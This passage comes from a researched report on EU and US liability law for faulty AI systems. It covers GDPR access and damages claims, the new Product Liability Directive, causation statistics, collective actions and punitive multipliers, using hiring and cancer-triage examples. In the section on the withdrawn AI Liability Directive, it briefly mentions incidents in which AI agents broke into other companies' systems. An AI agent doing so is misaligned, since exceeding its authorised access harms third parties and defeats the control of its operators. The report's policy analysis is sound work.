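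The Court also held that a company that wrongly refuses someone access to their data may owe compensation for the refusal, even if it processed the data lawfully. An applicant who can't find out whether a model scored her could claim for that uncertainty if she proves that it affected her. This gives employers a reason to answer access requests, though the award would cover her uncertainty and not the job she didn't get.

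Article 15 also entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions. In February 2025 the Court of Justice ruled in the case of an Austrian woman who was refused a mobile phone contract costing EUR 10 a month after an automated credit check. It held that the company that ran the check had to explain, in terms she could understand, how it had actually used her data. A complicated formula would not be enough, but the company might meet the requirement by telling her how far different data would have changed the result.

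That last kind of explanation is the most useful for finding a hidden failure. If the 53-year-old applicant learned that she would have scored 12 points more at 43, she would have found the fault without any statistics. The explanation would reveal less if the model inferred her age from other data, such as the year she left school, and the employer varied only her date of birth. For faults like those in OxRec, the formula would be more useful than a plain explanation, at least to an expert, who could compare its weights with the published ones.

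This right applies only to decisions that a machine makes alone. The Court eased this limit in December 2023, when it held that a credit bureau's score is itself an automated decision if the lender relies heavily on it. An employer could still argue that its recruiters look at the score and then decide for themselves.

Article 86 of the AI Act covers that situation, since its right to an explanation applies even if a human makes the decision. But the explanation has to come from the deployer, and an employer that bought the hiring model may know little more than the score. The right also applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide it.

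One person's explanation rarely shows whether a model treats a whole group badly, but many people's data might. Suppose a trade union asks 100 members over 50 to request their scores and results, and pays recruiters EUR 400 per application to judge who should have got through. A sound model would have wrongly rejected about five of them, and the faulty model about 25. The recruiters cost EUR 40,000, a tenth of what the company's own test costs, because the union already suspects which group is affected. The union has to choose the members before it knows who was rejected, or the sample will contain too many rejections and make any model look bad.

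Union members might also apply for jobs they don't want, just to see how the model scores them. An employer would struggle to call their access requests abusive, because the right of access exists to let people check whether their data is processed lawfully. If the members claimed damages themselves, though, the employer could reply that they had submitted their data in order to sue. The safest course would be to use the results to support a complaint or the claims of genuine applicants.

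Better access to information alone would not make the damages high enough. If all 20,000 victims found out and one in ten won EUR 100, the company would pay EUR 200,000. That equals the cost of repairing a fault it already knows about, but is far below the amount that would make it look for faults.

### Claims over a missing DPIA

The Court has not decided whether an applicant can sue an employer for never carrying out a DPIA, but two of its rulings suggest that she can. In 2023 it held that failing to keep the required records of processing, or to agree on who is responsible for what, doesn't make the processing unlawful, but that anyone harmed by the failure can seek compensation. In *Brillen Rottler*, it cited that case and held that Article 82 also covers breaches that don't involve processing data.

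The causal link is much harder to prove. The applicant would have to show that a DPIA would have spared her the damage, and the GDPR doesn't require a DPIA to include running the model on even one case. With a fault like OxRec's, she could argue at most that someone who had thought about the risks might have asked for a check of the software. Her claim would be stronger if nobody noticed an obvious risk because the DPIA was missing, for example that the employer had trained the model on the careers of its mostly young staff.

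The missing DPIA is probably more useful as evidence against the employer's defence. Once the applicant has proved that an inaccurate score harmed her, the employer has to show that it was not responsible, which will be difficult if it never considered what could go wrong. A software company that can supply good test results gives its customers evidence to show the court. This could matter to an employer that expects claims, but if damages are EUR 100 per victim, few employers will pay much more for a model that comes with such results.

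## Claiming damages under product liability and negligence law

A GDPR claim over a hiring model falls mainly on the employer that used it. Product liability law can hold the developer directly liable even if it wasn't careless, but lawyers long disagreed about whether software was a product. The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), usually called the Product Liability Directive, establishes that it is. It replaces a 1985 directive and applies to products placed on the market after 8 December 2026.

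The directive binds companies in a member state only once that state has written it into national law, which it must do by 9 December 2026. Many states will be late. In August, Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) reported that Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished, twelve states had drafts and seven had taken first steps. Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal and Spain had made no known progress. Germany adopted its law on 8 October, while Austria still had no government bill on 4 December, according to Januschewsky's *Neue Produkthaftung* (2026). Victims in the late states will have to rely on the old rules for now.

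### Who is liable, and for what harm

Software counts as a product however the company supplies it, including as an online service. The provider of an AI system counts as its manufacturer, and so does a company that sells somebody else's system under its own name. If a defective component made the product defective, the victim can claim the whole loss from the manufacturer of either the component or the product. Free open-source software is exempt when it is developed outside any business, but a company that builds it into a commercial product is liable for its defects and therefore has a reason to test it.

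A hospital is liable under the directive if it builds its own diagnostic tool or substantially modifies one it bought, but not if it only uses the tool. Developers can't exclude or limit their liability to victims by contract, and national law can't cap it. A large company can agree not to recover its losses from a small supplier of software components. The supplier then has less reason to test, although victims can still sue it directly.

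The boundary between software and information is less clear. In 2021 the Court of Justice held that a newspaper wasn't liable as a manufacturer for a health column that told readers to leave grated horseradish on the skin for hours instead of minutes, because the advice was not part of the newspaper as a product. The new directive also excludes information. A tool that sorts scans is plainly software, but a developer sued over a chatbot's medical advice might argue that the harm came from the information.

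The directive covers only three kinds of harm: death or personal injury, including medically recognised psychological harm; damage to property that isn't used exclusively for work; and the destruction or corruption of private data. Lost income counts if it results from one of these, for example when an injured person can't work. According to the recitals that introduce the directive, lost money, privacy infringements and discrimination do not trigger liability by themselves.

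Product liability therefore doesn't cover the screening example, whose victims lose job prospects but suffer no injury. A rejected applicant who became clinically depressed could try to claim, but a court would judge the model on its safety, not on how well it screened applicants. If such claims succeeded and paid EUR 20,000 each, the software company would need to expect 110 of them for testing to be worth its cost. An applicant might also argue that a wrong score is corrupted data, but that claim would fail because the employer uses the data professionally.

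AI agents that spend money raise the same problem. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) reports that the bank JPMorgan leaves customers to bear the losses its AI agent causes, and that the directive wouldn't change this.

Product liability law covers harm from a tool that delays a diagnosis. Suppose a software company sells hospitals a triage tool that moves suspicious scans to the front of the queue. A fault sends the scans of 1,000 patients with a serious cancer to the back, and doctors diagnose them months late. With a prompt diagnosis, 400 of them would have survived, but only 250 do, so the fault kills 150 people. If a court awards a family EUR 100,000 for each death, the harm is EUR 15 million.

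Suppose also that the chance of a fault and the costs of testing and repair are the same as in the screening example. The company then tests if it expects a released fault to cost it more than EUR 2.2 million, or 15% of the harm. Reaching that amount would take 22 successful claims, compared with 22,000 claims of EUR 100 each for the hiring fault.

### How the rules treat a developer that tests

A product is defective if it lacks the safety that the public is entitled to expect or that the law requires. Liability is strict, so a developer is liable even if it ran every reasonable test. It pays for the harm caused by the one fault in five that its test misses, which gives it a reason to buy a better test if one is worth the price.

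Some of the factors a court considers are favourable to a developer that repairs its product. A later update doesn't by itself prove that the earlier version was defective. A recall counts as evidence of a defect but doesn't create a presumption of one. Without these rules, a developer that found a fault might hesitate to fix it for fear that the fix would be treated as proof of a defect.

For a product meant to prevent harm, such as a smoke alarm, the court also considers whether the product failed to do so. A lawyer could argue that a triage tool is such a product, so a missed cancer is itself evidence of a defect. But every triage tool misses some cancers, and the public can hardly expect perfection, so the court will need statistics on how many a sound tool would miss.

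The developer has most of those statistics. Once a claimant shows that her claim is plausible, the court must order the developer to disclose relevant evidence, limited to what is necessary and proportionate. If the developer refuses, the court presumes that the product was defective. The developer may also have to compile existing data into a new document. Denmark's draft law expressly allows this, while Finland's limits courts to ordering how existing evidence is presented, according to Covington (2025).

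Disclosure rules alone would reward a developer that never tested, because it would have no report to hand over. A second presumption counters this. It applies when a product breaches mandatory safety requirements meant to protect against the harm that occurred, so a developer's failure to carry out a required assessment can help the claimant. The recitals give a similar example of a product that lacks the legally required means to log its operation.

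This presumption links damages to assessment and could be the most important part of the directive. If a claimant can show that the triage company skipped its assessment, the company may have to pay even when its tool is sound, unless it can prove that the tool is sound. It would then face claims after every release, not just after the one in four with a fault. Five successful claims per release, instead of 22, would be enough to make testing worthwhile.

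The developer has three ways to weaken the presumption.

- It can argue that the breach concerned its paperwork and not its product. This is easier for a missing quality management system, which is a duty of the company, than for missing risk management or poor accuracy, which the AI Act treats as requirements for the system itself.
- It can argue that the rule protects against some other harm. A missing security check doesn't help a patient whose scan went to the back of the queue.
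- It can wait until somebody sues and run the test then. Suppose there is an even chance of a lawsuit, that ten families would take part, and that they win whenever the tool is faulty. Testing before release costs the company an average of EUR 465,000 per release. Waiting costs EUR 325,000, because half the time it never pays for a test, and three times out of four the late test clears it.

Developers would have less reason to wait if they also risked a fine for the missing assessment. The presumption also depends on which safety rules are in force. The AI Act's duties for high-risk systems start only in December 2027 or later, but EU rules on medical devices already require evidence that a tool performs safely. The presumption could therefore apply to the triage tool from the beginning.

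A third presumption covers obvious malfunctions, such as a glass bottle that explodes in normal use, which almost by definition excludes hidden failures. Courts must also presume a defect, a causal link or both if the claimant faces excessive difficulty in proving them and shows that they are likely. The recitals mention machine learning as a source of such difficulty, and a claimant can prove the difficulty without explaining how the system works. The Finnish and Swedish drafts use less demanding wording than "excessive", which may conflict with the directive. A business group, the European Justice Forum, has asked the European Commission for guidance on the presumptions, according to Faegre Drinker's *Transposing the EU's New Product Liability Directive*.

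All this helps only a claimant who already suspects the tool, because she can't show that a claim is plausible without some reason to blame the software. The directive also leaves disclosure before a lawsuit to national law.

#### Faults that nobody could have found

A developer can avoid liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect, given the state of scientific and technical knowledge. The standard is the most advanced knowledge accessible to anyone, not what the developer knew. A company that never ran the EUR 400,000 test can't use this defence for a fault that the test would have found. A company that ran a test but missed a fault probably can't use it either, if a larger test would have caught the fault.

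The relevant period lasts as long as the developer controls the product, including while it can still supply updates. If, three years after release, researchers publish a better way to find errors in triage tools, the developer can no longer rely on the earlier state of knowledge and so has a reason to test again.

Countries may abolish the defence in some circumstances. Finland has never had it and will continue without it. Germany and most of the other states that have published their plans will keep it, sometimes with exceptions for products such as medicines. Whether a country keeps the defence probably makes little difference for ordinary software faults, because somebody could usually have found them. It would matter when a large language model behaves strangely in ways that no known test reveals.

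A developer can normally avoid liability by showing that the defect probably arose after it sold the product. This defence does not apply if the defect comes from software, an update or a missing safety update within the developer's control. If an update breaks a triage tool, for example, the developer is as responsible for the update as for the first version.

#### Time limits

A victim has three years to sue, counted from when she knew or should have known of the harm, the defect and the company responsible, so the period doesn't begin while the fault is still hidden. But her right expires ten years after the product came onto the market, or 25 years if an injury was slow to appear. OxRec had been in use for about seven years before the Dutch Inspectorate reported its faults. If an equally old triage tool turned out to be faulty, most victims would have about three years left to sue.

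The ten-year limit gives developers a reason to hide old faults, because a developer that finds one in the ninth year might escape many claims by saying nothing for a few months. The limit also makes large changes more expensive, since a substantial modification starts a new ten-year period. A repair usually wouldn't count as substantial unless it changed the product's purpose or made it riskier.

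### Proving that the fault caused the harm

Suppose the families prove that the triage tool was defective. They still have to prove that the fault caused each death, and here the numbers work against them. Of the 1,000 delayed patients, 750 died, but 600 would have died anyway. The chance that the delay caused any particular death is

(750 − 600) ÷ 750 = 20%.

If a court asks whether the delay more likely than not caused a particular death, it must answer no for every family, although everyone agrees that the fault killed 150 people. The probability that a fault caused a given harm exceeds one half only when the fault more than doubles the rate of that harm. US courts have used this threshold as a test. In 1995 a federal appeals court rejected claims that Bendectin, a drug for morning sickness, had caused birth defects, partly because no study showed that it more than doubled the risk.

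The same formula applies to the hiring model. If a fault raises the rate of wrong rejections from 5% to 7%, the chance that it caused any one of them is 2 ÷ 7, or 29%. If the fault affects only people over 50 and raises their rate from 5% to 25%, the chance that it caused an older applicant's wrong rejection is 20 ÷ 25, or 80%, so she can show that it probably did. Breaking results down by group can therefore help prove causation as well as reveal the fault.

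#### Rerunning the model

Developers can often test the effect of a software fault directly by running the corrected model on the same inputs and seeing whose result changes. No such test is possible for a drug taken during pregnancy. In the triage example, the test would identify the 1,000 delayed patients by name, so they would not need statistics to link the fault to the model's output.

The method needs the original inputs, the version that was in use and a correction that changes nothing else. Swapping two formulas back meets the last requirement, but retraining does not, because a retrained model will differ from the old one in many cases unrelated to the fault. If a language model gives different answers to the same input, each patient's inputs have to be run many times, and the result is again a probability.

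Even a perfect replay shows only who got the wrong output, not what would have happened to them with the right one. The Dutch minister could not answer that second question about OxRec either. In the triage example, the replay produces a list of 1,000 names, but the court still can't tell which 150 of the 750 people who died would have lived with the right output.

#### What the presumption of causation adds

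Under the directive, once a claimant establishes a defect, the court presumes causation if the harm is of a kind "typically consistent" with it. Death after a late cancer diagnosis may not qualify, although it seems to fit that wording. The recitals describe harm that the defect typically *causes*, judging mainly from similar cases, and in this example the defect causes only one death in five.

The developer may also rebut the presumption, and the best evidence for doing so is the same set of statistics that proved the defect. It can concede that its tool was faulty and show that four out of five of these patients would have died anyway. Whether that is enough for a rebuttal is for the courts to decide, and the answer matters a great deal:

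| How the court treats causation | Award per death | Total if all 750 families claim | Claims needed before testing pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| More likely than not | EUR 0 | EUR 0 | No number is enough |
| Presumption, not rebutted | EUR 100,000 | EUR 75 million | 22 |
| Award in proportion to the 20% chance | EUR 20,000 | EUR 15 million | 110 |
| Award for the survival chance lost | EUR 15,000 | EUR 11.25 million | 147 |

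The first approach makes the developer pay nothing, and the second makes it pay five times the harm. The second gives the right total if only one family in five claims. The third, Shavell's proportional liability, gives the right total only if everyone claims.

The last row follows the method Massachusetts's highest court adopted for medical negligence in 2008, in *Matsuyama v. Birnbaum*. It subtracts the chance of survival after the mistake from the chance before it, here 40% minus 25%, and awards that share of the full amount. The total awarded is less than the total harm because the 250 patients who survived also lost part of their chance but receive nothing. In 2005 the British House of Lords rejected claims for a lost chance in *Gregg v Scott*, where the claimant's chance of a cure had fallen from 42% to 25%. The Product Liability Directive covers death and personal injury, and it is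 unclear whether a lost chance counts as either.

The rule for excessive difficulty may not help these families, because they would still have to show that a causal link is likely, and a 20% probability is not likely in the ordinary sense of the word. The rule does meaningfully lower the standard of proof in countries where judges want to be almost certain.

The presumptions help most with proving the defect. A single missed cancer doesn't show that a tool is defective, because sound tools miss cancers too. But under the recitals, a court may treat a product as defective if it belongs to the same production series as one already proven defective. The Court of Justice had applied this idea to pacemakers in 2015, and copies of one version of a model are more alike than any two pacemakers. States also have to publish final appeal judgments, and the Commission must collect them in a database,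 so the second family to sue should find it much easier than the first.

### The withdrawn AI Liability Directive

People who lose money or suffer discrimination because of a faulty model can still sue under national negligence law. They have to prove that the developer was careless, usually without the disclosure and presumptions available in product cases. National laws also differ on compensation for purely financial loss, which French law grants fairly readily and German law much less so.

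In September 2022 the Commission proposed a second directive, the AI Liability Directive, to make such claims easier. It would have let courts order developers and users of high-risk systems to disclose evidence, even before a lawsuit if the company had refused a request. If a company disobeyed the order, the court would have presumed it careless. If the claimant showed that the developer had breached a duty meant to prevent the harm, the court would have presumed that the breach led to the system's output, as long as this was reasonably likely.

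The proposal would have given developers a reason to carry out the AI Act's required assessments, since skipping one would have made claims against them easier to win. But the presumption covered only the link between the developer's fault and the model's output. A rejected applicant would still have had to prove that her wrong score harmed her, which almost none of the victims in the screening example could do.

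The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025 as part of a drive to simplify EU law. In October 2026 the European Parliament debated whether to bring it back (Stanciuc, 2026, *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*). The Socialists and Greens want a new proposal. Alex Agius Saliba, a Maltese Socialist, called the withdrawal "a big mistake". Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green, compared AI to an exploding phone charger, whose maker has to pay for the damage, and asked for a law that also covers testing and development. Arba Kokalari, a Swedish centre-right member, replied that the AI Act already gives Europe a full rulebook, parts of which are not yet in force, and that Europe needs less regulation.

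The two sides were largely discussing different problems. If AI software burns down a house, the Product Liability Directive already makes the developer liable, as it would the maker of a faulty charger. But the recent incidents behind the debate involved AI agents that broke into other companies' systems. The directive doesn't help those companies, because only individuals can claim and because a manufacturer isn't liable for a product it has neither put on the market nor put into service. In *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026), Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, an AI governance non-profit, describes the worry that companies' experiments can harm people and businesses that lack adequate protection.

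Kokalari's argument best supports waiting for the AI Act's duties before adding more. It doesn't address the complaint about compensation, since a fine under the AI Act goes to the state. Neither side seems to have said much about small losses spread over many people. A revived directive might help people with large losses, such as a family wrongly refused a mortgage, but not people who never learn of their losses.

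### Negligence and product claims in the United States

American product liability is mainly state law, and most states distinguish two types of defect that matter for models. Makers are strictly liable for manufacturing defects, which are departures from a product's intended design. Swapped formulas like OxRec's would count as this type. A product has a design defect if a reasonable alternative design would have made it safer, and courts judge this much as they judge negligence. A triage tool that works as intended but misses cancers in women under 40 would fall under this second type, and the claimant would usually have to show that a better model was feasible. Developers thus face the stricter rule for mistakes that a simple check of the software would find.

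As in Europe, a product claim normally requires injury or damage to property, so people who lose only money have to look elsewhere.

#### Rulings and settlements

The best-known ruling on AI software as a product concerns Character.AI, a chatbot service. Megan Garcia sued after her 14-year-old son, who had used it heavily, killed himself. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let most of her claims proceed and treated the app as a product for claims about its design, but not for claims about the ideas expressed in its conversations. In January 2026 the company and Google agreed to settle her case and several others. The ruling showed other developers that a court may treat a chatbot as a product, but because the settlement terms were not disclosed, the case doesn't show them how much they might have to pay for a defect.

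The financial cost to the company was much clearer in a case about Tesla's driver-assistance system. In August 2025 a Florida jury held Tesla one-third responsible for a 2019 crash that killed a young woman and badly injured her boyfriend. Tesla's share came to about $243 million, including $200 million in punitive damages, which are meant to punish rather than compensate. The plaintiffs' expert had recovered crash data that Tesla said it could not find. In the EU, a claimant can ask the court to order a company to disclose such evidence and benefits from a presumption of defect if the company refuses, but the EU directive provides only compensation, not punitive damages.

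In both cases, the victim's family knew from the start that the victim had been harmed and which product was involved. The lawsuit closest to a hidden failure is *Mobley v. Workday*, which concerns hiring software and rests on discrimination law. Derek Mobley, who is over 40, says employers that use Workday's software rejected him for more than 100 jobs. In May 2025 a federal judge in California allowed him to notify other applicants aged 40 and over that they could join. Workday denies that its software discriminates.

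The central question in that case is whether the software's recommendations harm older applicants more than younger ones. The parties can use statistics to answer it, without showing why a particular employer rejected a particular person. This is a major advantage of US claims over disparate impact, meaning a practice that harms one group disproportionately, whatever its purpose. The court must still consider individual rejections when it decides who gets back pay. Disparate-impact claims also cover only faults that follow age, sex, race or another protected trait, so they would not help if the hiring fault rejected 20,000 people more or less at random.

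Error rates alleged in lawsuits can be misleading. In a suit against the insurer UnitedHealth, patients allege that a model used to cut off care for elderly people had an error rate above 90%. They base this on appeals, in which more than 90% of the denials were reversed, but they also say that only about 0.2% of patients appeal. Those who do may have the strongest cases, so the figure shows little about the other 99.8%. Estimating the true rate would require reviewing a random sample of denials. In February 2025, a federal judge in Minnesota allowed the patients' claims for breach of contract to continue and dismissed several others.

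Federal courts also reject damages claims from people whom a fault has not yet concretely harmed. In *TransUnion v. Ramirez* (2021), a credit bureau had wrongly marked 8,185 people as possible matches for a government list of terrorists and drug traffickers, because its software compared only first and last names. The Supreme Court held that only the 1,853 people whose reports had gone to other businesses could claim damages for the error, because the rest had a false alert in their files but no concrete injury. A developer therefore faces less risk of paying damages for a fault in its stored data than for the same fault once somebody has acted on it.

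#### Bills that would extend or limit liability

Senators Dick Durbin, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, introduced the AI LEAD Act in September 2025. It would classify AI systems as products under federal law and let individuals and attorneys general sue developers for defective design or inadequate warnings. Its definition of harm includes financial and reputational injury, so it would reach further than the EU directive and could cover the victims in the screening example. They would still have to discover the fault and prove their losses.

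The RISE Act, introduced by the Republican senator Cynthia Lummis in June 2025, would go in the opposite direction by protecting developers from many lawsuits over tools that doctors, lawyers and other professionals use. In return, developers would have to publish details of their model and document its known limitations and failure modes. The triage company could qualify without testing the tool well. Because the duty covers only *known* failures, a developer that tested less would have less to disclose, and hospitals would rely on a document that left out failures the developer had not looked for.

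Since January 2026, California has barred companies that develop, modify or use AI from defending themselves by arguing that the system caused the harm autonomously. Lawmakers proposed further safeguards for AI over the summer and early autumn of 2026, according to Law360's *Product Liability's Regulatory & Legislative Recap So Far*.

#### Laws that only an attorney general can enforce

Several states have imposed duties on AI developers that victims can't sue to enforce. Colorado's 2024 law on high-risk AI, as passed, required developers to take reasonable care against discrimination but left enforcement to the state's attorney general. California's 2025 law on the most advanced models and Texas's AI law, both in force since January 2026, also leave enforcement to the states' attorneys general.

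Like a regulator, an attorney general can act without a victim, and can also sue over harm to thousands of people at once. For diffuse harm, this is better than a right to sue that nobody uses. But the threat of enforcement depends on a single office with many other duties, much as it does under New York City's hiring law. Statutes that only the attorney general can enforce may also stop a victim from relying on the breach in her own lawsuit. A developer that skips a required assessment may then face only a fine, whereas in the EU it also risks a presumption against it in court.

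The Texas law is meant to reward testing by giving a developer a defence if it discovers a violation through its own tests, including adversarial tests, in which testers try to make the system misbehave. This should make developers less afraid of what tests might find. But the law also gives every developer 60 days to fix a violation after the attorney general notifies it, and a developer that does so owes no penalty. A developer can therefore save the cost of testing and wait for a notice before fixing anything.

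## Combining small claims, setting the award and making sure it is paid

When victims sue one by one, the software company in the screening example pays for 0.5% of the harm, but it will test only if it expects to pay for about 37%. A legislature can try to close that gap by combining the claims, raising the awards and making sure the developer can pay them. Combining the claims helps most, but it isn't enough alone.

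### Opting in and opting out

In a collective action, one claimant sues for many people with similar claims. An opt-in rule limits the action to people who sign up, while an opt-out rule includes everyone affected except those who ask to leave. The difference matters a great deal for hidden failures, because people who don't know that a model harmed them won't sign up.

Suppose there is a 10% chance that somebody discovers the hiring fault and wins a collective action over it. What the company expects to pay then depends on the details of the rule:

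| Rule | Bill if the action succeeds | Average bill per faulty release |
|---|---|---|
| Opt-out, and the company pays for every victim | EUR 6 million | EUR 600,000 |
| Opt-out, but a quarter of victims collect and the company keeps the rest | EUR 1.5 million | EUR 150,000 |
| Opt-in, and one victim in ten signs up | EUR 600,000 | EUR 60,000 |

Only the first rule gives the company a reason to spend EUR 200,000 repairing a fault it knows about. None of the rules comes near the EUR 2.2 million that would make it look for faults. Legal bills don't change this much, because if somebody sues over one fault in five and the defence costs EUR 1 million, they add an average of EUR 200,000 per fault.

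The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2020/1828* (2020), known as the Representative Actions Directive, requires every member state to let approved bodies, such as consumer organisations, sue for groups of consumers. Each state chooses between opt-in and opt-out, but people who live in another country must always opt in. States also decide what happens to unclaimed money, which changes the bill in the table by a factor of four. *From Collective Harm to Redress* (2026), a newsletter from BEUC, the European federation of consumer groups, reports that by September 2026 only Spain had not yet written the directive into its law, partly because its politicians disagree about opt-out and outside funding.

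The directive covers breaches of listed EU laws, including the GDPR and the AI Act. It protects consumers, meaning people acting outside their trade or profession. A borrower with a wrong credit score clearly qualifies, but a job applicant may not.

Approved bodies can also ask for an injunction, an order to stop a practice. They can do this without anyone signing up and without proving that anybody lost money or that the company was careless, so an injunction suits a fault whose victims nobody can identify. But a state may require the body to consult the company first and give it two weeks to stop. A developer that repairs the fault in that time pays only for the repair, so the threat of an injunction gives it no reason to look for the fault earlier.

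### Six years of Dutch collective actions

The Netherlands goes further than most EU countries in letting people combine claims. Since January 2020, a law known as WAMCA has let a foundation or association claim damages for everyone in a defined group who lives in the Netherlands and doesn't opt out. The law covers any kind of harm, so it would include claims for job applicants.

The claimant organisation registers its case, and others then have at least three months to bring a rival one. The court checks that each organisation is representative, well run and adequately funded, then appoints one to lead, defines the group and lets people opt out. The two sides must try to settle before the court considers whether the defendant did anything wrong. If it did, the court can sort the victims into categories and set a sum for each. This suits model failures well because the court can base the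 categories on a rerun of the corrected model.

*Five years of WAMCA* (Rijnhout, Arons and colleagues, 2025), an official evaluation of the Dutch mass claims law, found 95 collective actions up to April 2025 but no final judgment on collective damages. DutchNews reported in *Five years on, Dutch mass claim law has yet to deliver* (2025) that the law had not produced any compensation after five years. Courts of first instance took an average of 554 days to decide whether a case could proceed. Professionals told Rijnhout and colleagues that this delay removes the defendant's incentive to settle, though they were generally glad that the law exists.

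The Privacy Collective, a Dutch foundation, sued the software companies Oracle and Salesforce in 2020. It accuses them of collecting and processing data on 10 million Dutch internet users for commercial purposes, and wants at least EUR 500 for each user. In July 2026 the Dutch Supreme Court sent the case back for a new assessment of whether the foundation represents enough of these users to sue, according to Houthoff's *Supreme Court rules on jurisdiction, representativeness and similarity* (2026). An appeal court had relied on "likes" on the foundation's website without checking whether they came from these users.

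The Supreme Court wants a claimant to have the support of a sufficiently large part of the group. Victims of a hidden failure can hardly support a case about something they haven't noticed. But the court doesn't insist on members or sign-ups, and is willing to infer support if the people in an organisation are a balanced reflection of the group. A trade union might pass this test on behalf of older applicants if it has enough members over 50 who have recently applied for jobs.

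The opt-out rule is in doubt for GDPR claims. Under Article 80 of the GDPR, people can give an association a mandate to claim damages for them. An Amsterdam court decided in 2023 that Article 80 doesn't prevent collective claims for people who have given no mandate (*Applied country report the Netherlands*, 2024). In August 2025 a Rotterdam court hearing a case against Amazon put the question to the Court of Justice (Official Journal of the European Union, *Case C-523/25, Stichting Data Bescherming Nederland*, 2025). The Court had not answered by August 2026. If it requires a mandate, GDPR damages claims will move from the first row of the table to the last.

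Organisations with non-commercial aims can use a lighter procedure if they don't ask for damages. By April 2025 courts had decided 55% of these cases on the merits, compared with 21% of ordinary ones. A union could use this route to get an order against a faulty hiring model. It would have to persuade the court that the case isn't just a prelude to a claim for money, and judges haven't settled what counts as one.

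### Lloyd v Google and the search for a uniform sum

A collective claim is cheap to run only if the court can award everyone the same amount without assessing each person's case. *Lloyd v Google* tested whether English courts would allow this. Google had bypassed iPhone users' privacy settings in 2011 and 2012 to track their browsing, and Richard Lloyd, a consumer campaigner, sued on behalf of about 4 million of them without asking them to sign up. The judgment in *Lloyd v Google LLC* records that his lawyers suggested £750 each, or about £3 billion in total. A commercial litigation funder financed the claim, according to the UK Supreme Court's *Lloyd (Respondent) v Google LLC (Appellant)* (2021).

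Lloyd argued that every user had lost control of their data and could claim damages for that alone. The Supreme Court unanimously disagreed. Under the pre-GDPR British law that applied, a claimant had to prove financial loss or distress, and the court needed to know what Google had done with each person's data. Some users had presumably visited many of the sites involved and others almost none. A uniform award could be no higher than what the least affected user deserved, which was close to nothing.

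The judges suggested that Lloyd could have asked first for a ruling that Google broke the law, and users could then have claimed individually. He hadn't proposed this, and the court thought this was doubtless because it would not pay if each person had to prove a loss, as SCL's *Supreme Court finds for Google and reverses Court of Appeal decision* explains. The first stage produces no damages for its funder to share.

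A claim for all 1,000,000 applicants in the screening example would fail for the same reason, since 980,000 of them got the result they would have got anyway. A claim limited to the other 20,000 is much stronger, because each of them lost roughly the same small chance of a job. But someone would have to pay to obtain the software company's records and find out who they are.

### What funders will pay for

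Litigation funders pay the costs of a case in return for part of the proceeds. Mondaq's *Trend report almost 5 years of class actions under the WAMCA* reports that funders and international claimant firms have become more active in the Netherlands since 2020, and Freshfields reports that funders are entering the German market for data claims. Funders rarely publish how they choose their cases, but the costs and expected proceeds greatly limit which ones they can fund.

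Suppose a collective action costs EUR 1 million and the funder receives 25% of any award. If an action for the 20,000 victims won EUR 6 million, the funder would receive EUR 1.5 million, so it needs a chance of winning above 67% to expect a profit. If instead the employers had no legal basis for using the applicants' data, a court might award EUR 100 to each of the 1,000,000 applicants. The funder would then receive EUR 25 million and need only a chance above 4%. Funders will therefore prefer cases in which a company visibly did the same thing to millions of people, and testing a model does nothing to prevent such conduct.

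The Dutch cases fit this pattern. BEUC points to a study of the 16 collective GDPR actions brought there up to July 2026, which together claim more than EUR 80 billion, an average of EUR 5 billion each. In Austria, noyb writes in *Oberster Gerichtshof* that a class action against the credit bureau CRIF over data on millions of people can go ahead. CRIF scores people, but the Austrian supreme court's ruling concerns the company's use of data from address publishers, not the accuracy of its scores.

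EU law focuses more on funders' influence than on their choice of cases. Under the Representative Actions Directive, a funder may not back a case against its own competitor or unduly influence decisions such as a settlement, and a court can refuse to hear an organisation whose funding breaks these rules. Checking the funding takes time. The Dutch foundation SOMI sued the social media company X in August 2024. In May 2026 the court asked for more evidence about SOMI's funders, and in October it let the case proceed, as SOMI (2026) announced.

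Public money could support cases that funders turn down, such as the action for the 20,000 at even odds, which a consumer group could bring with a grant. The European Commission's *Representative Actions Directive* explains that the directive allows this and that states have to help approved bodies exercise their right to sue. But a state willing to pay for such cases might do better to pay for inspections, since an inspector doesn't have to wait for harm.

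### Raising the award to make up for missing claims

A developer that will be held liable only some of the time can still face the right incentive if it pays more each time. If a fault causes harm h and the chance of liability is q, an award D costs the developer qD on average. For that to equal the harm, the court has to set

D = h ÷ q.

A developer with a one-in-four chance of being caught should pay four times the harm. Polinsky and Shavell (1998) base their advice to courts on this rule in *Punitive Damages*. They argue that deterrence ordinarily justifies punitive damages if, and only if, the injurer had a significant chance of escaping liability. American courts look instead at how reprehensible the conduct was and how rich the defendant is. Polinsky and Shavell also doubt that punitive damages punish companies in any useful sense, because shareholders and customers often bear the cost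 rather than the culpable employees.

If there is a 10% chance that the fault is discovered and claims succeed, the hiring company pays an average of EUR 600,000 for a faulty release. To make testing worthwhile for the company, courts would have to award 3.7 times the harm, or about EUR 22 million. To make it bear the full harm on average, they would have to award ten times the harm, or EUR 60 million. A victim who lost EUR 300 would then receive EUR 3,000.

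A court would struggle to apply this rule because it sees only the faults that came to light. An authority could help by inspecting releases at random. If inspections suggested that 20 of the 100 hiring models on the market had a fault, and two of those 20 had led to a successful action, q would be about 10%.

The multiplier also has to fall when the developer discloses the fault itself. Suppose a company finds a year-old fault that has already cost victims EUR 6 million. If it stays quiet, it faces a 10% chance of paying EUR 60 million. If it discloses the fault and compensates the victims, it pays EUR 6 million for certain, which is the same on average. If a court multiplied the award in both cases, the company would pay EUR 60 million for certain after disclosing, so it would do better to stay quiet.

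Awards this large also run into the judgment-proof problem. If the chance of liability is 10%, no award can induce a company with less than EUR 22 million to test.

EU law discourages damages multipliers for reasons that have little to do with this arithmetic. The Court of Justice limits GDPR awards to the damage suffered, and lawmakers wrote in the preamble to the Representative Actions Directive that courts should avoid punitive damages, to prevent abuse. In much of Europe, punishment is reserved for the state, which must respect procedural safeguards and legal maximums when it imposes fines. A multiplied award on top of a fine would also punish the same breach twice.

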